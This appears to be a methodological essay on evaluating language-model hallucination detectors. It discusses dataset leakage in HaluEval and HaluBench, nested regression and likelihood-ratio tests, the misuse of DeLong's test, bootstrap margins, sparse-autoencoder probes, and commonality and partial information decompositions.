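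Hussain and Kantarcioglu looked for the same problem across six datasets. They ran 22 detection methods on Llama-3.3-70B and four of them on another 11 models. They also built a control that measures only the similarity between texts, with no access to hidden states or token probabilities. On HaluEval, the control reached an AUROC of 0.98, higher than nearly all of the detectors. It scored 0.89 on a set of legal questions and 0.71 on MedHallu, a medical benchmark.

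One of their own probes, DRIFT, uses changes in hidden states from layer to layer. It scored 0.96 on HaluEval's prewritten answers, but only 0.62 when Llama-3.3-70B answered the questions itself. This suggests that most of the original performance came from the way the dataset was made. Some of the drop may have other causes, since a model's own mistakes can be subtler than errors written on purpose, and so harder to detect.

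The control compares the answer with the reference, so it can't serve as a simple baseline on new questions, where no reference exists. Its high score does show that a dataset leaks the label. Hussain and Kantarcioglu treat a detector's lead of less than 0.05 over the control as a sign of leakage. This again compares separate scores, so it doesn't measure what the detector adds.

Their most positive result came from two supervised probes, DRIFT and SAPLMA (Azaria and Mitchell's classifier). Both scored about 0.91 on HaluBench with Llama-3.3-70B and averaged 0.88 across the 12 models. The control scored 0.77. Hussain and Kantarcioglu class HaluBench as a dataset of freely generated answers and conclude that these probes detect a real internal signal.

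*Lynx* (Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced HaluBench, describes it differently. The benchmark's roughly 15,000 examples come from six sources. For four of them, GPT-4o changed correct answers slightly to make them wrong. The fifth, HaluEval, is by far the largest. Only the sixth, 900 examples from RAGTruth, contains errors that models made naturally. Human graders agreed with the labels on 94% of a sample from the four rewritten sources, so those labels seem sound. HaluBench's weakness is that nearly all its wrong answers were deliberately written to be wrong.

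Results from other datasets fit this reading. When Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained DRIFT on HaluEval, it scored 0.725 on HaluBench but only 0.507 on RAGTruth. When trained and tested on RAGTruth, DRIFT and SAPLMA both scored about 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. The HaluBench result may still reflect a real signal, but showing this would require a comparison with a text classifier trained on the same examples. Such a classifier scored 0.996 on HaluEval, so it might well match the probes. The same caution applies to the probe's lead over log-probability on HaluBench, the example given in the discussion of fitted baselines.

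The paper also reports some scores inconsistently. The text says every method scores between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but the table lists 0.78 for a method based on the variance of hidden states and 0.39 for another. DRIFT's score on MedHallu is 0.55 in the main table but 0.89 in a table meant to verify the high scores. The paper also describes the control's score on HaluBench inconsistently. Chen and colleagues reached the general finding about HaluEval independently with a different method, so it doesn't depend on these figures, but the smaller differences between detectors are less reliable.

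### Checks to run before fitting a model

The most useful check is to have the model under test answer the questions itself, without seeing any prewritten wrong answer. *CHORD* (2026) does this with HaluEval. It gives the model the question and the supporting passage, and uses the prewritten hallucination only for grading. *HalluSAE* (2026) still relies on HaluEval's own samples, training and testing a detector on 900 hallucinated and 900 factual ones. It balances them for length, which removes one clue but leaves differences in wording. It also includes a test on 4,000 TriviaQA examples.

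Freshly generated answers need new labels, so the next check is to compare two labelling methods on the same answers and detector scores. If the increment is 0.06 with one set of labels and 0.01 with the other, the researcher should read the answers on which the two disagree to find out why. People also need to grade a random sample to estimate how often each method is wrong. A sample made up of disagreements, like much of the one Janiak and colleagues used, helps find the causes of errors but overstates how common they are. Refusals should have their own category, and the judge should not be a model that the detector or the baseline also uses.

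A text-only classifier can reveal differences in style. It should be given only the answer, not the question or any supporting documents, so it has little chance to check facts. If it is almost always right, the dataset isn't suitable for testing detectors. A moderate score on freshly generated answers is less worrying, because a rambling or heavily hedged answer may really be more likely to be wrong. A company could use these cues too, so they belong in the baseline. TruthfulQA falls between these cases, as the SURFACE6 results indicate.

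Researchers should also split the training and test data by question, so that all answers to one question fall in the same set. HaluEval has one right and one wrong answer to each question. If one is in the training data, a classifier that has memorized it can predict the label of the other. Several questions may also share a source document, so Chen and colleagues split their data by document.

A detector can learn which kinds of question are hard even when the training and test sets share no questions. If every question has one right and one wrong answer, a classifier that sees only the question can do no better than chance. But when a model regenerates the answers, it gets some questions right and others wrong, so the same classifier can beat chance. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction* argues that published scores partly reflect information in the question alone,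 and that this part doesn't carry over to new domains. Testing a question-only classifier shows how large that part is for a given dataset.

Finally, the labels shouldn't depend on the token limit, the maximum length a model may write. If the limit cuts off a response before the final answer, a grading script may mark it wrong even though the model would have answered correctly. A probe can then seem to predict errors when it only predicts that the response will hit the limit. A token limit changed some labels in Kirin's study of a looped reasoning model. Researchers can count how many responses in each class hit the limit, rerun those with a higher limit, and see how many labels change.

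## Measuring what a detector adds with nested models

Once the labels and test data have passed these checks, a researcher can measure what the detector adds by fitting two models. One predicts errors from the simple baselines alone, and the other uses the same baselines plus the detector. Statisticians call the models nested because the smaller one is the larger one with the detector's weight set to zero. This is the same two-step regression that psychologists use, except that the outcome is binary, because each answer is either right or wrong.

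### The procedure

Suppose the researcher has 2,000 questions and a language model's answers to them.

1. Split the questions, for example into 1,400 for fitting and 600 for testing, and keep all answers to a question on the same side.
2. Get a score for every answer from a version of the detector whose training data did not include that answer.
3. On the 1,400 fitting questions, fit a logistic regression that predicts errors from the baselines.
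4. On the same questions, fit it again with the detector's score added, and let all the weights change.
5. Freeze both models and compare their predictions on the 600 test questions.

The easiest mistake is to skip the precaution in step 2. A linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 weights, enough to separate 1,400 training answers perfectly even if the labels were random. The probe's scores on those answers would look flawless, so the regression would give it nearly all the weight. The combined model would then do badly on the test questions, and a useful probe might seem to add nothing.

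To avoid this, the researcher can divide the 1,400 questions into five groups of 280, train the probe on four groups, score the fifth, and repeat until every group has scores. To score the test questions, the researcher trains the probe on all 1,400. A trained baseline, such as a word-count classifier, needs to be scored the same way, but token entropy and semantic entropy don't, because they aren't fitted to the labels.

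Both regressions predict p, the probability that an answer is wrong. With baselines x₁ to xₖ and a detector score s, they are

baseline model: log(p/(1 − p)) = a + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ

larger model: log(p/(1 − p)) = a′ + b₁′x₁ + … + bₖ′xₖ + c·s

The primes indicate that the baselines' weights change when the detector is added. If the detector largely repeats token entropy, the regression can divide the weight between them in many ways with little effect on the predictions, so the size of c doesn't reliably measure how much the detector adds. The baseline model may also need curved terms, such as the square of answer length, to allow for higher risk in both very short and very long answers.

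The researcher should choose the probe's layer, the baselines and any curved terms before looking at the test questions. SISCER (2021), a set of course notes from the University of Washington, recommends locking down the final model before testing it, and warns that cross-validation doesn't assess the final fitted model.

### Likelihood, AUROC and log loss

The likelihood-ratio statistic measures how much better the larger model fits the fitting data. If y is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, a model's log-likelihood is

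ℓ = Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)],

where the sum runs over all answers. The statistic is G = 2(ℓ₁ − ℓ₀), with 1 for the larger model and 0 for the baseline model. G can't be negative, because an extra predictor never makes the best fit worse. If the detector adds nothing, G approximately follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, and exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time. These figures assume an ordinary logistic regression, but many machine-learning packages shrink the weights by default, so the researcher has to turn that off.

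G depends on the number of answers as well as on the detector. Suppose the detector improves the average log-likelihood by 0.005 per answer. With 300 answers, G would be 3, which isn't significant, but with 1,400 it would be 14, which is highly significant. So G can show that the detector adds something, but not whether it adds enough to be useful. The test also assumes that answers are independent, so including ten answers to one question would make the evidence look stronger than it is. Using one answer per question in this test solves that problem.

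Small samples cause false alarms too. Chen, Samuelson and colleagues (2013), in *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers*, simulated 15 existing predictors and a useless new one. The useless predictor should have been significant in 5% of likelihood-ratio tests, but it was significant in 10.3% with 90 cases and 5.5% with 960.

The change in AUROC is the larger model's AUROC on the test questions minus the baseline model's. Unlike G, it can be negative. It is easy to interpret but depends only on how the models rank the answers, so it would be zero if the detector made the probabilities more accurate without changing their order. It also averages over every possible threshold, including many that no company would use.

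Log loss is −ℓ/n, the average penalty per answer, computed on the n test answers. The improvement is the baseline model's log loss minus the larger model's. This measure does respond to the accuracy of the probabilities, but a few confident mistakes can dominate it. The penalty for a wrong answer is 0.69 if the model gave it a 50% chance of being wrong, and 6.9 if the model gave it a 0.1% chance. Ten mistakes of the second kind among 600 answers would add 0.115 to the average, far more than the 0.005 in the example above. If AUROC improves but log loss gets worse, the detector is probably improving the ranking while the probabilities are badly calibrated.

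### A worked example with two scores

In a simplified case, we can calculate the increment from the two scores' AUROCs and their correlation. Suppose each score follows one bell curve among the right answers and another among the wrong ones, and all the curves have the same width. Let d be the distance between the centres of a score's two curves, in standard deviations, and let r be the correlation between the two scores within each class. A score's AUROC is then Φ(d/√2), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z.

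Bansal and Pepe (2011), in *When Does Combining Markers Improve Classification Performance*, worked out the best combination of two such scores for medical tests. Its separation D is given by

D² = (d₁² + d₂² − 2r·d₁d₂)/(1 − r²),

and its AUROC is Φ(D/√2).

The buyer's token entropy has an AUROC of 0.80, so d₁ is 1.190. The vendor's detector has an AUROC of 0.82, so d₂ is 1.295. With a correlation of r = 0.3, D² = (1.417 + 1.676 − 0.924)/0.91 = 2.38, so D is 1.54 and the combined AUROC is 0.862. The table gives results for other correlations and for a weaker detector with an AUROC of 0.70.

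| Within-class correlation | Baseline at 0.80 plus detector at 0.82 | Baseline at 0.80 plus detector at 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.893 | 0.839 |
| 0.3 | 0.862 | 0.813 |
| 0.62 | 0.836 | 0.800 |
| 0.9 | 0.820 | 0.841 |

If the vendor's detector has a correlation of 0.9 with token entropy, it adds 0.020, and the two together do no better than the detector alone. The weaker detector adds 0.039 if it is uncorrelated with token entropy. A buyer who already has token entropy would therefore gain more from the detector with the lower AUROC.

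As the weaker detector's correlation with token entropy, r, increases, its increment falls to zero and then rises again, because its best weight is proportional to d₂ − r·d₁. That weight is zero when r = d₂/d₁, or 0.62 here, where the detector separates right from wrong answers only as well as expected from its correlation with token entropy. At higher correlations, the weight is negative, and the detector helps by cancelling noise that the two scores share. Even a detector with an AUROC of 0.5 would raise the baseline's AUROC from 0.80 to 0.834 if the correlation were 0.5.

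Real scores don't follow the formula exactly. For the two Gabriel and Wang results discussed earlier, it predicts gains of 0.026 and 0.009, but the measured gains were 0.045 and 0.017. The formula ranks the two cases correctly but underestimates both gains by nearly half. One likely reason is that the correlation across all answers tends to be higher than the correlation within each class, because both scores rise when an answer is wrong. Another is that the share of ten samples that agree can take only a few values, so it doesn't follow a bell curve. The formula is useful for planning a study, but the researcher still has to fit the two models.

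### Why DeLong's test misbehaves

Medical researchers often test both a new predictor's weight in a regression and the change in AUROC from adding it, and the results can conflict. Vickers, Cronin and Begg (2011), in *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers*, describe a study that used body mass index to help predict high-grade prostate cancer. The regression weight for body mass index was highly significant (p = 0.001), but AUROC rose only from 0.718 to 0.725, and that rise was not significant (p = 0.6).

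The usual test for a difference in AUROC is DeLong's (1988), which divides the difference by its estimated standard error and compares the result with a standard normal distribution. This works for two fixed scores measured on the same cases, such as two laboratory tests. Demler, Pencina and D'Agostino (2012), in *Misuse of DeLong test to compare AUCs for nested models*, showed that it fails for nested models fitted and tested on the same data, because the difference in AUROC isn't normally distributed when the added predictor has no association with the outcome.

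Seshan, Gonen and Begg (2011), in *Comparing ROC Curves Derived From Regression Models*, give two reasons. First, DeLong's test assumes the cases are independent, but every prediction from a fitted model depends on weights estimated from all the cases together. Second, fitting the regression sets the sign of the new predictor's weight. A useless predictor gets a positive weight if it happens to be slightly higher among wrong answers and a negative weight if it happens to be lower. AUROC usually rises either way, whereas the test assumes a useless predictor will lower it half the time. In one set of 5,000 simulations, the test statistic had a mean of 0.353 and a variance of 0.232, instead of the 0 and 1 the test assumes.

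These errors make the test far too conservative. In simulations by Vickers and colleagues with 500 cases, DeLong's test gave a significant result for a useless predictor less than 1% of the time, instead of the expected 5%. It also missed most real improvements. When a weak but useful predictor raised the true AUROC from about 0.58 to 0.60, the likelihood-ratio test detected the improvement in 60% of simulations and DeLong's test in 10%. A researcher who uses DeLong's test to compare nested models could therefore conclude that a useful detector adds nothing.

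### Testing the coefficient once

Vickers and colleagues argue that the two tests address the same hypothesis, so researchers should run only the regression test and report the change in AUROC as a description. *Testing for improvement in prediction model performance* (Pepe, Kerr and colleagues, 2012) proves that "the new predictor has zero weight" and "AUROC does not improve" are the same hypothesis when both models give the true probabilities.

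The proof uses the fact that the true probability of an error, given the baselines and the detector, ranks answers at least as well as any other rule based on the same information. Its ROC curve, which plots the share of errors caught against the share of correct answers wrongly flagged, is therefore never below the baseline model's curve. If the areas under the two curves are equal, the curves must be identical. Pepe and colleagues show that each answer's probability of error must then be the same with or without the detector.

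They illustrate this with data on 284 patients examined for a narrowed kidney artery. Adding a blood test to a baseline of age, weight and an examination finding raised AUROC from 0.78 to 0.82. The blood test's regression weight was significant (p < 0.001), and so was the AUROC gain under DeLong's test (p = 0.014). When they added random noise to the blood test, the regression weight was still significant (p = 0.009), but the AUROC gain no longer was (p = 0.12).

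The gain of 0.04 would have made a practical difference. With the threshold set to catch 80% of true cases, the share of healthy patients sent for an invasive procedure fell from 44% to 31%. Pepe and colleagues consider the size of the gain more important than any test of whether it is zero.

Chen, Samuelson and colleagues object that Vickers and colleagues blamed AUROC for errors that came from misusing DeLong's test. In their simulations of two fixed models compared on new data, the test gave false positives about 5% of the time, as it should. Seshan and colleagues reply in effect that new data don't remove the whole problem. Fitting a model gives a useless predictor a small weight by chance, and on new data that weight only adds noise. The larger model's true AUROC is then slightly below the baseline model's, so DeLong's test may find a real difference even though the predictor has no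 value. Its rate of significant results in these cases ranged from 2% to 9%.

The two tests serve different purposes. A buyer who will run one particular fitted model wants to know how well it performs on new answers, and can measure this on the test questions. A researcher who wants to know whether the detector adds any information to the baseline should test its weight in the regression. That test requires a baseline model with roughly the right form, as Pepe and colleagues acknowledge. Researchers seldom know the right form for signals such as token entropy and answer length, so a significant weight is weak evidence for a detector if performance on the test questions doesn't improve.

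### The paired bootstrap and a margin fixed in advance

The researcher can compute a confidence interval for the increment by resampling the test questions. Each resample draws 600 questions at random, with replacement, from the original 600 and includes every answer to each question drawn. The researcher computes the difference between the two models' AUROCs on each of 2,000 resamples, and the middle 95% of these differences form the interval.

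Using the same sample for both models makes the comparison paired. A sample with many easy questions tends to raise both AUROCs, and much of that effect cancels out in the difference between them. Drawing whole questions matters because answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together. If 100 questions have ten answers each and the correlation within a question is 0.5, an average over the 1,000 answers is about as precise as an average over 182 independent answers. A bootstrap that drew single answers would therefore give too narrow an interval.

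This bootstrap keeps the two fitted models fixed, so it leaves out the variation from fitting them on different questions. To include that variation, the researcher can also resample the fitting questions and refit both models each time, keeping the fitting and test questions separate. In simulations by Pepe and colleagues, a bootstrap that refitted the models on the same data was still too cautious, with a false positive rate of 1.2% to 1.4%, but it found many more real improvements than DeLong's test. Intervals close to zero are therefore approximate.

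The medical paper *Limited Incremental Value of Six Haemogram-Derived Inflammatory Indices for Detecting Endometrial Carcinoma* shows how to report a negative result with this approach. It used the likelihood-ratio test as its main test, and none of the six blood-count measures was significant. It still gave intervals for the change in AUROC, to show how large an improvement was still consistent with the data.

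To interpret an interval, the researcher needs a margin, the smallest increment that would matter in practice. Pepe and colleagues recommend that any test based on performance check whether the improvement exceeds such a minimum rather than zero. The table shows how to interpret some invented intervals with a margin of 0.02.

| 95% interval for the change in AUROC | Reading with a margin of 0.02 |
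|---|---|
| 0.025 to 0.060 | Adds enough to matter |
| 0.005 to 0.045 | Adds something, perhaps not enough |
| 0.004 to 0.015 | Adds something, but too little to matter |
| −0.006 to 0.012 | Adds little or nothing |
| −0.010 to 0.045 | Unresolved |

The buyer can choose a margin by translating AUROC into errors caught. Suppose a company's model gives 10,000 answers a day, of which 500 are wrong, and the company can tolerate false alarms on 5% of the right answers. Under the bell-curve assumptions, a baseline with an AUROC of 0.80 would catch about 162 of the errors, compared with about 182 at 0.82 and about 230 at 0.862. If catching 20 more errors a day is not worth the vendor's fee, the margin should be above 0.02.

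The researcher has to fix the margin before seeing the results, as a study of error probes on reasoning traces did with a margin of 0.05. Otherwise, they could pick the margin that gives the conclusion they want. For example, Kirin's result on school mathematics problems has an interval from 0.021 to 0.112, so the probe adds enough to matter with a margin of 0.02, but we can't be sure that it does with a margin of 0.05.

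### Reclassification indices

Some medical researchers found AUROC too insensitive to new predictors and looked for other measures. Pencina (2007) and colleagues proposed two, now called the net reclassification index and the integrated discrimination improvement. A later version of the first, which needs no risk categories, is

NRI = 2 × [P(risk goes up | wrong answer) − P(risk goes up | right answer)],

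where "risk goes up" means that the larger model gives a higher probability of error than the baseline model. The integrated discrimination improvement takes the average predicted risk of wrong answers minus that of right answers, and measures how much this gap widens.

The NRI counts a move from 0.30 to 0.31 the same as a move from 0.30 to 0.90, so many tiny changes can produce a large value. It is also easy to misread because its scale runs to 2. For the kidney patients, it was 0.54 when AUROC rose by 0.04. Kerr (2023) warns in course notes that extensive reclassification doesn't imply better performance, and Bansal, Kerr and Pepe (2012), in *Further insight into the incremental value of new markers*, argue that measures of this kind lack a useful clinical interpretation. The significance test for the integrated discrimination improvement, much like DeLong's test, is faulty when the new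 predictor is useless. Neither index seems to give a buyer any information beyond the change in log loss and the number of extra errors caught.

### The quiver of arrows

Nested models measure what a detector adds when it is used with the baselines. A company may instead plan to pick one method and use it alone. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) designed a test for that situation, which they call the "quiver of arrows". The quiver is the set of methods someone already has, and the new method is an extra arrow.

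To measure what a new method adds, the researcher first trains every method in the existing set, chooses the one with the highest AUROC on validation data, and records its AUROC on separate test data. The researcher then adds the new method to the set and repeats the process. The increment is the second test score minus the first. It is zero if an old method still has the highest validation AUROC. It is negative if the new method is chosen but scores lower on the test data than the method it replaced.

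Kantamneni and colleagues used this method to evaluate sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder converts a hidden state into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, in the hope that each number will correspond to a recognisable concept. A probe could then use a few relevant concepts and ignore the rest, which might help when training data are scarce. The list is computed from the hidden state, so it can't add information, but it might make the existing information easier to use.

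The researchers collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a headline made the front page and whether a named athlete plays basketball. They took hidden states from Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google. The existing set contained five probing methods, including logistic regression and a small neural network, and the researchers tried ten settings for each. With up to 1,024 training examples, a sparse-autoencoder probe scored best on the validation data for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding these probes to the set slightly lowered the average test AUROC.

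The average didn't improve with fewer training examples or unbalanced classes either. For mislabelled training data and changed test inputs, the validation data would have been misleading, so the researchers compared the probes directly. The ordinary probes did better on average. A feature for "living room" had a test AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the text into French. The main results held on Llama-3.1-8B.

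The researchers favoured the ordinary probes by picking the layer where those worked best, but they also favoured the sparse autoencoders by using test scores to pick their settings. Adding several new probes at once makes it more likely that one is selected because it scored well on the validation data by luck, which could hurt the sparse autoencoders' results. That can't explain the whole result, since the best sparse-autoencoder probe also had a lower average AUROC than logistic regression in a direct comparison.

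The quiver can miss a gain that nested models would find. In the worked example, adding an uncorrelated detector that scores 0.70 raises the baseline from 0.80 to 0.839. The quiver would select the baseline whether or not the detector was included, and so record no gain. A researcher could catch this by adding the combined model as another arrow. All the baselines in this study used hidden states, so the results show what sparse autoencoders add to ordinary probes, not what hidden states add to simple baselines that don't use them.

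The study also shows how much a result can depend on the baseline. Earlier work had found a small advantage for sparse autoencoders when the probe used every token instead of only the last. Kantamneni and colleagues reproduced this advantage, with the share of tasks on which sparse-autoencoder probes won rising from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the ordinary probes still used only the last token. When the researchers added ordinary probes that learned which tokens to weight, the share fell to 8.7%. The paper describes 60 tasks for this experiment, but the percentages correspond to 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46, so they differ by at most eight tasks.

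Later evidence appears mixed. Gallifant and colleagues reported in 2025 that sparse-autoencoder features beat ordinary probes on safety-related tasks. They used features from all tokens and reduced each feature to on or off, while their ordinary probes used only the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues found that reducing features to on or off made performance worse. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, concludes that the positive and negative findings need not contradict each other, because the studies differ in their features, classifiers, baselines and ways of combining tokens.

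*SynthSAEBench* (2026) avoids some of these differences by using artificial hidden states whose true features are known. Logistic regression probes on the hidden states recovered 4,096 of these features with an average F1 of 0.974, while the best sparse autoencoder reached about 0.88. The probes' average AUROC was 0.9999, so a sparse autoencoder could add almost nothing.

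## Separating shared from unique information

Someone who already has the baseline needs to know the increment from nested models, but that number doesn't show how much the detector and the baseline overlap. In the earlier bell-curve table, a strong detector that overlapped with token entropy had an increment of 0.036, almost the same as the 0.039 for a weaker detector that was unrelated to token entropy.

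The increment also depends on which signal comes first. In Gabriel and Wang's tests, adding semantic agreement to first-token entropy improved performance by 0.021 on average, while adding first-token entropy to semantic agreement improved it by 0.048. Both signals catch some of the same errors, and those errors count toward whichever signal comes first.

### Commonality analysis

Commonality analysis, a regression method from the 1960s, separates this shared credit from the credit that belongs to one signal alone. For two signals, A and B, it needs three fitted models: one with A, one with B and one with both. A convenient score for a logistic regression is McFadden's R²,

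R² = 1 − ℓ/ℓ*,

where ℓ is the model's log-likelihood and ℓ* is that of a model that gives every answer the same probability of being wrong. It is 0 if the signals don't help and 1 if they predict perfectly. The three parts are

unique part of A = R²(A, B) − R²(B)

unique part of B = R²(A, B) − R²(A)

common part = R²(A) + R²(B) − R²(A, B).

The table works through two invented cases.

| | Token entropy and a probe | Token entropy and answer length |
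|---|---|---|
| R² of token entropy alone | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| R² of the other signal alone | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| R² of both | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Unique part of token entropy | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Unique part of the other signal | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Common part | 0.10 | −0.10 |

The probe adds 0.15 to R² if it enters first and 0.05 if it enters second. The difference, 0.10, is the common part. Each unique part is an increase in R² that the likelihood-ratio test already compares with zero, so only the common part is new information here.

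### When the common part is negative

In the table's other case, answer length predicts nothing by itself but raises R² by 0.10 when added to token entropy. Suppose a short right answer has an entropy of 1, a short wrong one 3, a long right one 3 and a long wrong one 5. Entropy alone has an AUROC of 0.875, because the short wrong answer ties with the long right one. Length alone has an AUROC of 0.5. Subtracting 2 from the entropy of the long answers gives both right answers a value of 1 and both wrong ones a value of 3, which separates them perfectly.

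Statisticians call length a suppressor here because it removes irrelevant variation from another predictor. A researcher who tested each signal separately and kept only those that predicted well alone would discard length. A negative common part means the signals together predict more than the sum of what each predicts alone. Two signals can also overlap in some respects and correct each other in others, so a common part near zero doesn't prove that they share nothing.

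### Averaging over the orders

With more than two signals, there are many possible orders. Dominance analysis, which David Budescu proposed in 1993, compares two signals by adding each of them to every combination of the others. One signal dominates if its gain is larger every time. A later version averages the gains, which gives the same result as the Shapley value from game theory. For two signals, the average credit for A is

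½ × [R²(A) + R²(A, B) − R²(B)],

or its unique part plus half of the common part. In the first case above, token entropy gets 0.15 and the probe 0.10.

*TwinD* (2026) uses this average to explain why a deepfake detector's AUROC changes on a new dataset. Both the real images and the fakes differ between datasets, so the method swaps one kind at a time, in both orders, and averages the change from swapping each kind over the two orders.

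Averaging removes the dependence on order, but for a buyer, the signals it already has set the order. A company that already has token entropy gains 0.05 by adding the probe, not 0.10. The average is more useful to a researcher who wants to describe a group of signals without treating any as the baseline.

### A token-level study with a fixed order

Itkin (2026), in *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection*, trained recurrent networks to mark the hallucinated words in RAGTruth answers. The networks used 20 text features, such as whether a word occurs in the source document, and seven entailment features, which estimate whether the document supports or contradicts each sentence. Six more features came from a small outside language model and measured how surprising each word was. The published gains imply these scores:

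| Features | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Text | 0.826 |
| Text and entailment | 0.835 |
| Text and language model | 0.837 |
| All three | 0.843 |

Entailment features add 0.009 if they enter second and 0.006 if they enter last. Language-model features add 0.011 if they enter second and 0.008 if they enter last. The remaining −0.003, which Itkin labels an interaction, can be read as overlap, meaning that the two groups share 0.003 of what they add to text.

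The text features are in every run, so the results don't show how much of the 0.826 the other features could have supplied. Text would add only 0.043 to the entailment and language-model features if those reached 0.80 without it, but 0.193 if they reached 0.65. The best entailment feature scored 0.641 on its own and the best text feature that Itkin lists scored 0.616, but tests of single features don't show how much the other features could supply together. A full analysis would need all seven combinations of the three groups, and the study ran four.

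The gains are also small compared with the noise. They come from one training run, and the scores match those of a type of network whose AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.008 across ten runs. The gains also vary with the classifier. Adding both groups to text raised AUROC by 0.017 with this network, 0.013 with another recurrent network and 0.028 with logistic regression.

*Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also uses a fixed order. It starts with a token's position in the answer, then adds several published detectors, and adds log-likelihood and entropy last. Any information that these two simple signals share with the detectors is therefore credited to the detectors. Someone deciding whether to use a detector would want log-likelihood and entropy added before it, to see what it contributes beyond them.

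One of Itkin's other experiments includes all three fits. On answers from open models, the 33 features scored 0.819, features based on a second model's attention to the source document scored 0.838, and the two sets together scored 0.866. The paper concludes that they capture orthogonal aspects of hallucination. Under the bell-curve formula, though, uncorrelated signals with these scores would reach about 0.91 together. By the same formula, a combined score of 0.866 implies a within-class correlation of nearly 0.5, so the sets overlap considerably, although they also complement each other.

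This example also shows why AUROC is a poor scale for commonality analysis. Measured from 0.5, the common part is 0.338 + 0.319 − 0.366 = 0.291. Uncorrelated signals with the same separate scores would still have a common part of about 0.25, partly because AUROC can't rise above 1. McFadden's R² can't rise above 1 either, but it exaggerates the overlap less. Under the same bell-curve assumptions, with equal numbers of hallucinated and non-hallucinated words, the common part of these uncorrelated signals would be less than a fifth of their combined R², compared with about 60% of their combined score above chance on the AUROC scale.

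A badly fitted combined model can make the common part too large. On answers from Mistral-7B, Itkin's features scored 0.833 and hidden states 0.631, but the two together scored only 0.793. Extra information can't hurt an ideal classifier, so the network probably overfitted to the 16,384 added inputs. The formula would give a common part of 0.171, more than the 0.131 above chance that hidden states achieve alone. Replacing the raw hidden states with a probe's out-of-sample score makes overfitting less likely.

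### A decomposition of confidence scores

The closest published example of commonality analysis on detector scores is Kumaran (2026), *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*. Four language models answered multiple-choice questions without writing out their reasoning. Kumaran compared three signals: the calibrated probability of the chosen option, confidence stated in words, and confidence stated as a number. All three are simple baselines, so the study doesn't show what a probe or a sampling method would add.

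Kumaran fitted all seven combinations of the three signals and divided McFadden's R² into a unique part for each signal and one shared part. For GPT-4o on 2,000 factual questions, the option probability had an AUROC of 0.74, and the two stated confidences had 0.58 and 0.60. The total R² was 0.137, of which 81.8% was unique to the option probability, 17.8% was shared, and 0.2% was unique to each stated confidence. A 0.2% share corresponds to a likelihood-ratio statistic of about 0.7, below the 3.84 needed for significance. Both stated confidences did better than chance, but neither added anything detectable to the other two signals.

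The two stated confidences may still add something beyond the option probability as a pair. The shared part pools every kind of overlap, including information that the two confidences share with each other but not with the option probability. Comparing the model with all three signals to the one with the option probability alone would show whether the pair adds anything.

A signal's unique share also depends on the outcome being predicted. Kumaran later asked each model whether to give its answer to a user or withhold it. When the regression predicted that decision instead of correctness, the unique share of GPT-4o's numerical confidence rose from 0.2% to 16.4%.

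Kumaran also fitted a linear regression predicting stated confidence from the option probability, then tested whether the residual predicted correctness. For Gemma 4 on the factual questions, the residual had an AUROC of 0.41 for correctness, so higher values went with more errors. Kumaran takes such reversals as evidence that stated confidence contains something other than an estimate of correctness.

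The remainders' AUROCs may partly be an artefact of the subtraction. On a harder question set, Gemma 4 stated a confidence of 100 for more than 98% of its answers. This score contains almost no information, yet its remainder had an AUROC of 0.215, about as far below chance as the option probability's 0.79 is above it. Subtracting a multiple of the option probability from a nearly constant score produces a remainder that ranks answers in the reverse order. Kumaran treats this case as degenerate, but stated confidences that cluster near the top of the scale could have a milder form of the same problem. The nested regressions avoid it, and give Gemma 4's stated confidence on this question set a unique share of only 0.9%.

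### Partial information decomposition

A common part can combine overlap with suppression, and commonality analysis reports only their net effect. Partial information decomposition, which Paul Williams and Randall Beer introduced in 2010, tries to measure the two separately. It starts from mutual information, I(Y; A), which is how much knowing signal A reduces uncertainty about the outcome Y on average. If a regression gives the true probabilities, McFadden's R² estimates this reduction as a share of the original uncertainty.

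The method divides the information from both signals into four parts:

I(Y; A, B) = redundant + unique to A + unique to B + synergistic.

Redundant information is available from either signal alone, while synergistic information is available only from both together. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) compares redundancy to two letters with the same message, and synergy to an encrypted letter and another explaining how to decrypt it.

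If A and B are identical, all their information is redundant. At the other extreme is an exclusive-or outcome, which occurs when exactly one of two conditions holds. Suppose a customer-service model should refuse only the questions its manual doesn't cover. Signal A is whether the model refused, and signal B is whether the manual covers the question. The response is wrong if both are true or both are false, which is an exclusive-or of A and "not covered". If all four combinations are equally common, neither signal alone predicts errors, but together they provide one bit of synergistic information. A logistic regression with separate terms for A and B would miss this information unless it also included a term for their product.

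The information A adds once B is known is the conditional mutual information,

I(Y; A | B) = I(Y; A, B) − I(Y; B) = unique to A + synergistic.

The "unique part" in commonality analysis therefore includes synergy, and the common part equals redundancy minus synergy. *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (Halder, Zhang and Dutta, 2026) gives an example in which the outcome is three coin tosses. Signal A reveals the first two tosses and an encrypted version of the third. Signal B reveals the second toss and the key. A adds two bits to B, one unique (the first toss) and one synergistic (the third), but the size of the increment alone doesn't show this split.

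Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* that a model computes its token probabilities from its hidden states. Token entropy therefore can't add any information once the full final hidden states are known. It may still add information to a probe's score, because the probe reduces thousands of numbers to one and can lose information that entropy keeps.

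### Competing definitions of redundancy

The three quantities I(Y; A), I(Y; B) and I(Y; A, B) don't determine all four parts. If we treat the invented R² values for token entropy and the probe as shares of the original uncertainty, and no part can be negative, redundancy could be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.15.

| Part | Lowest redundancy | Highest redundancy |
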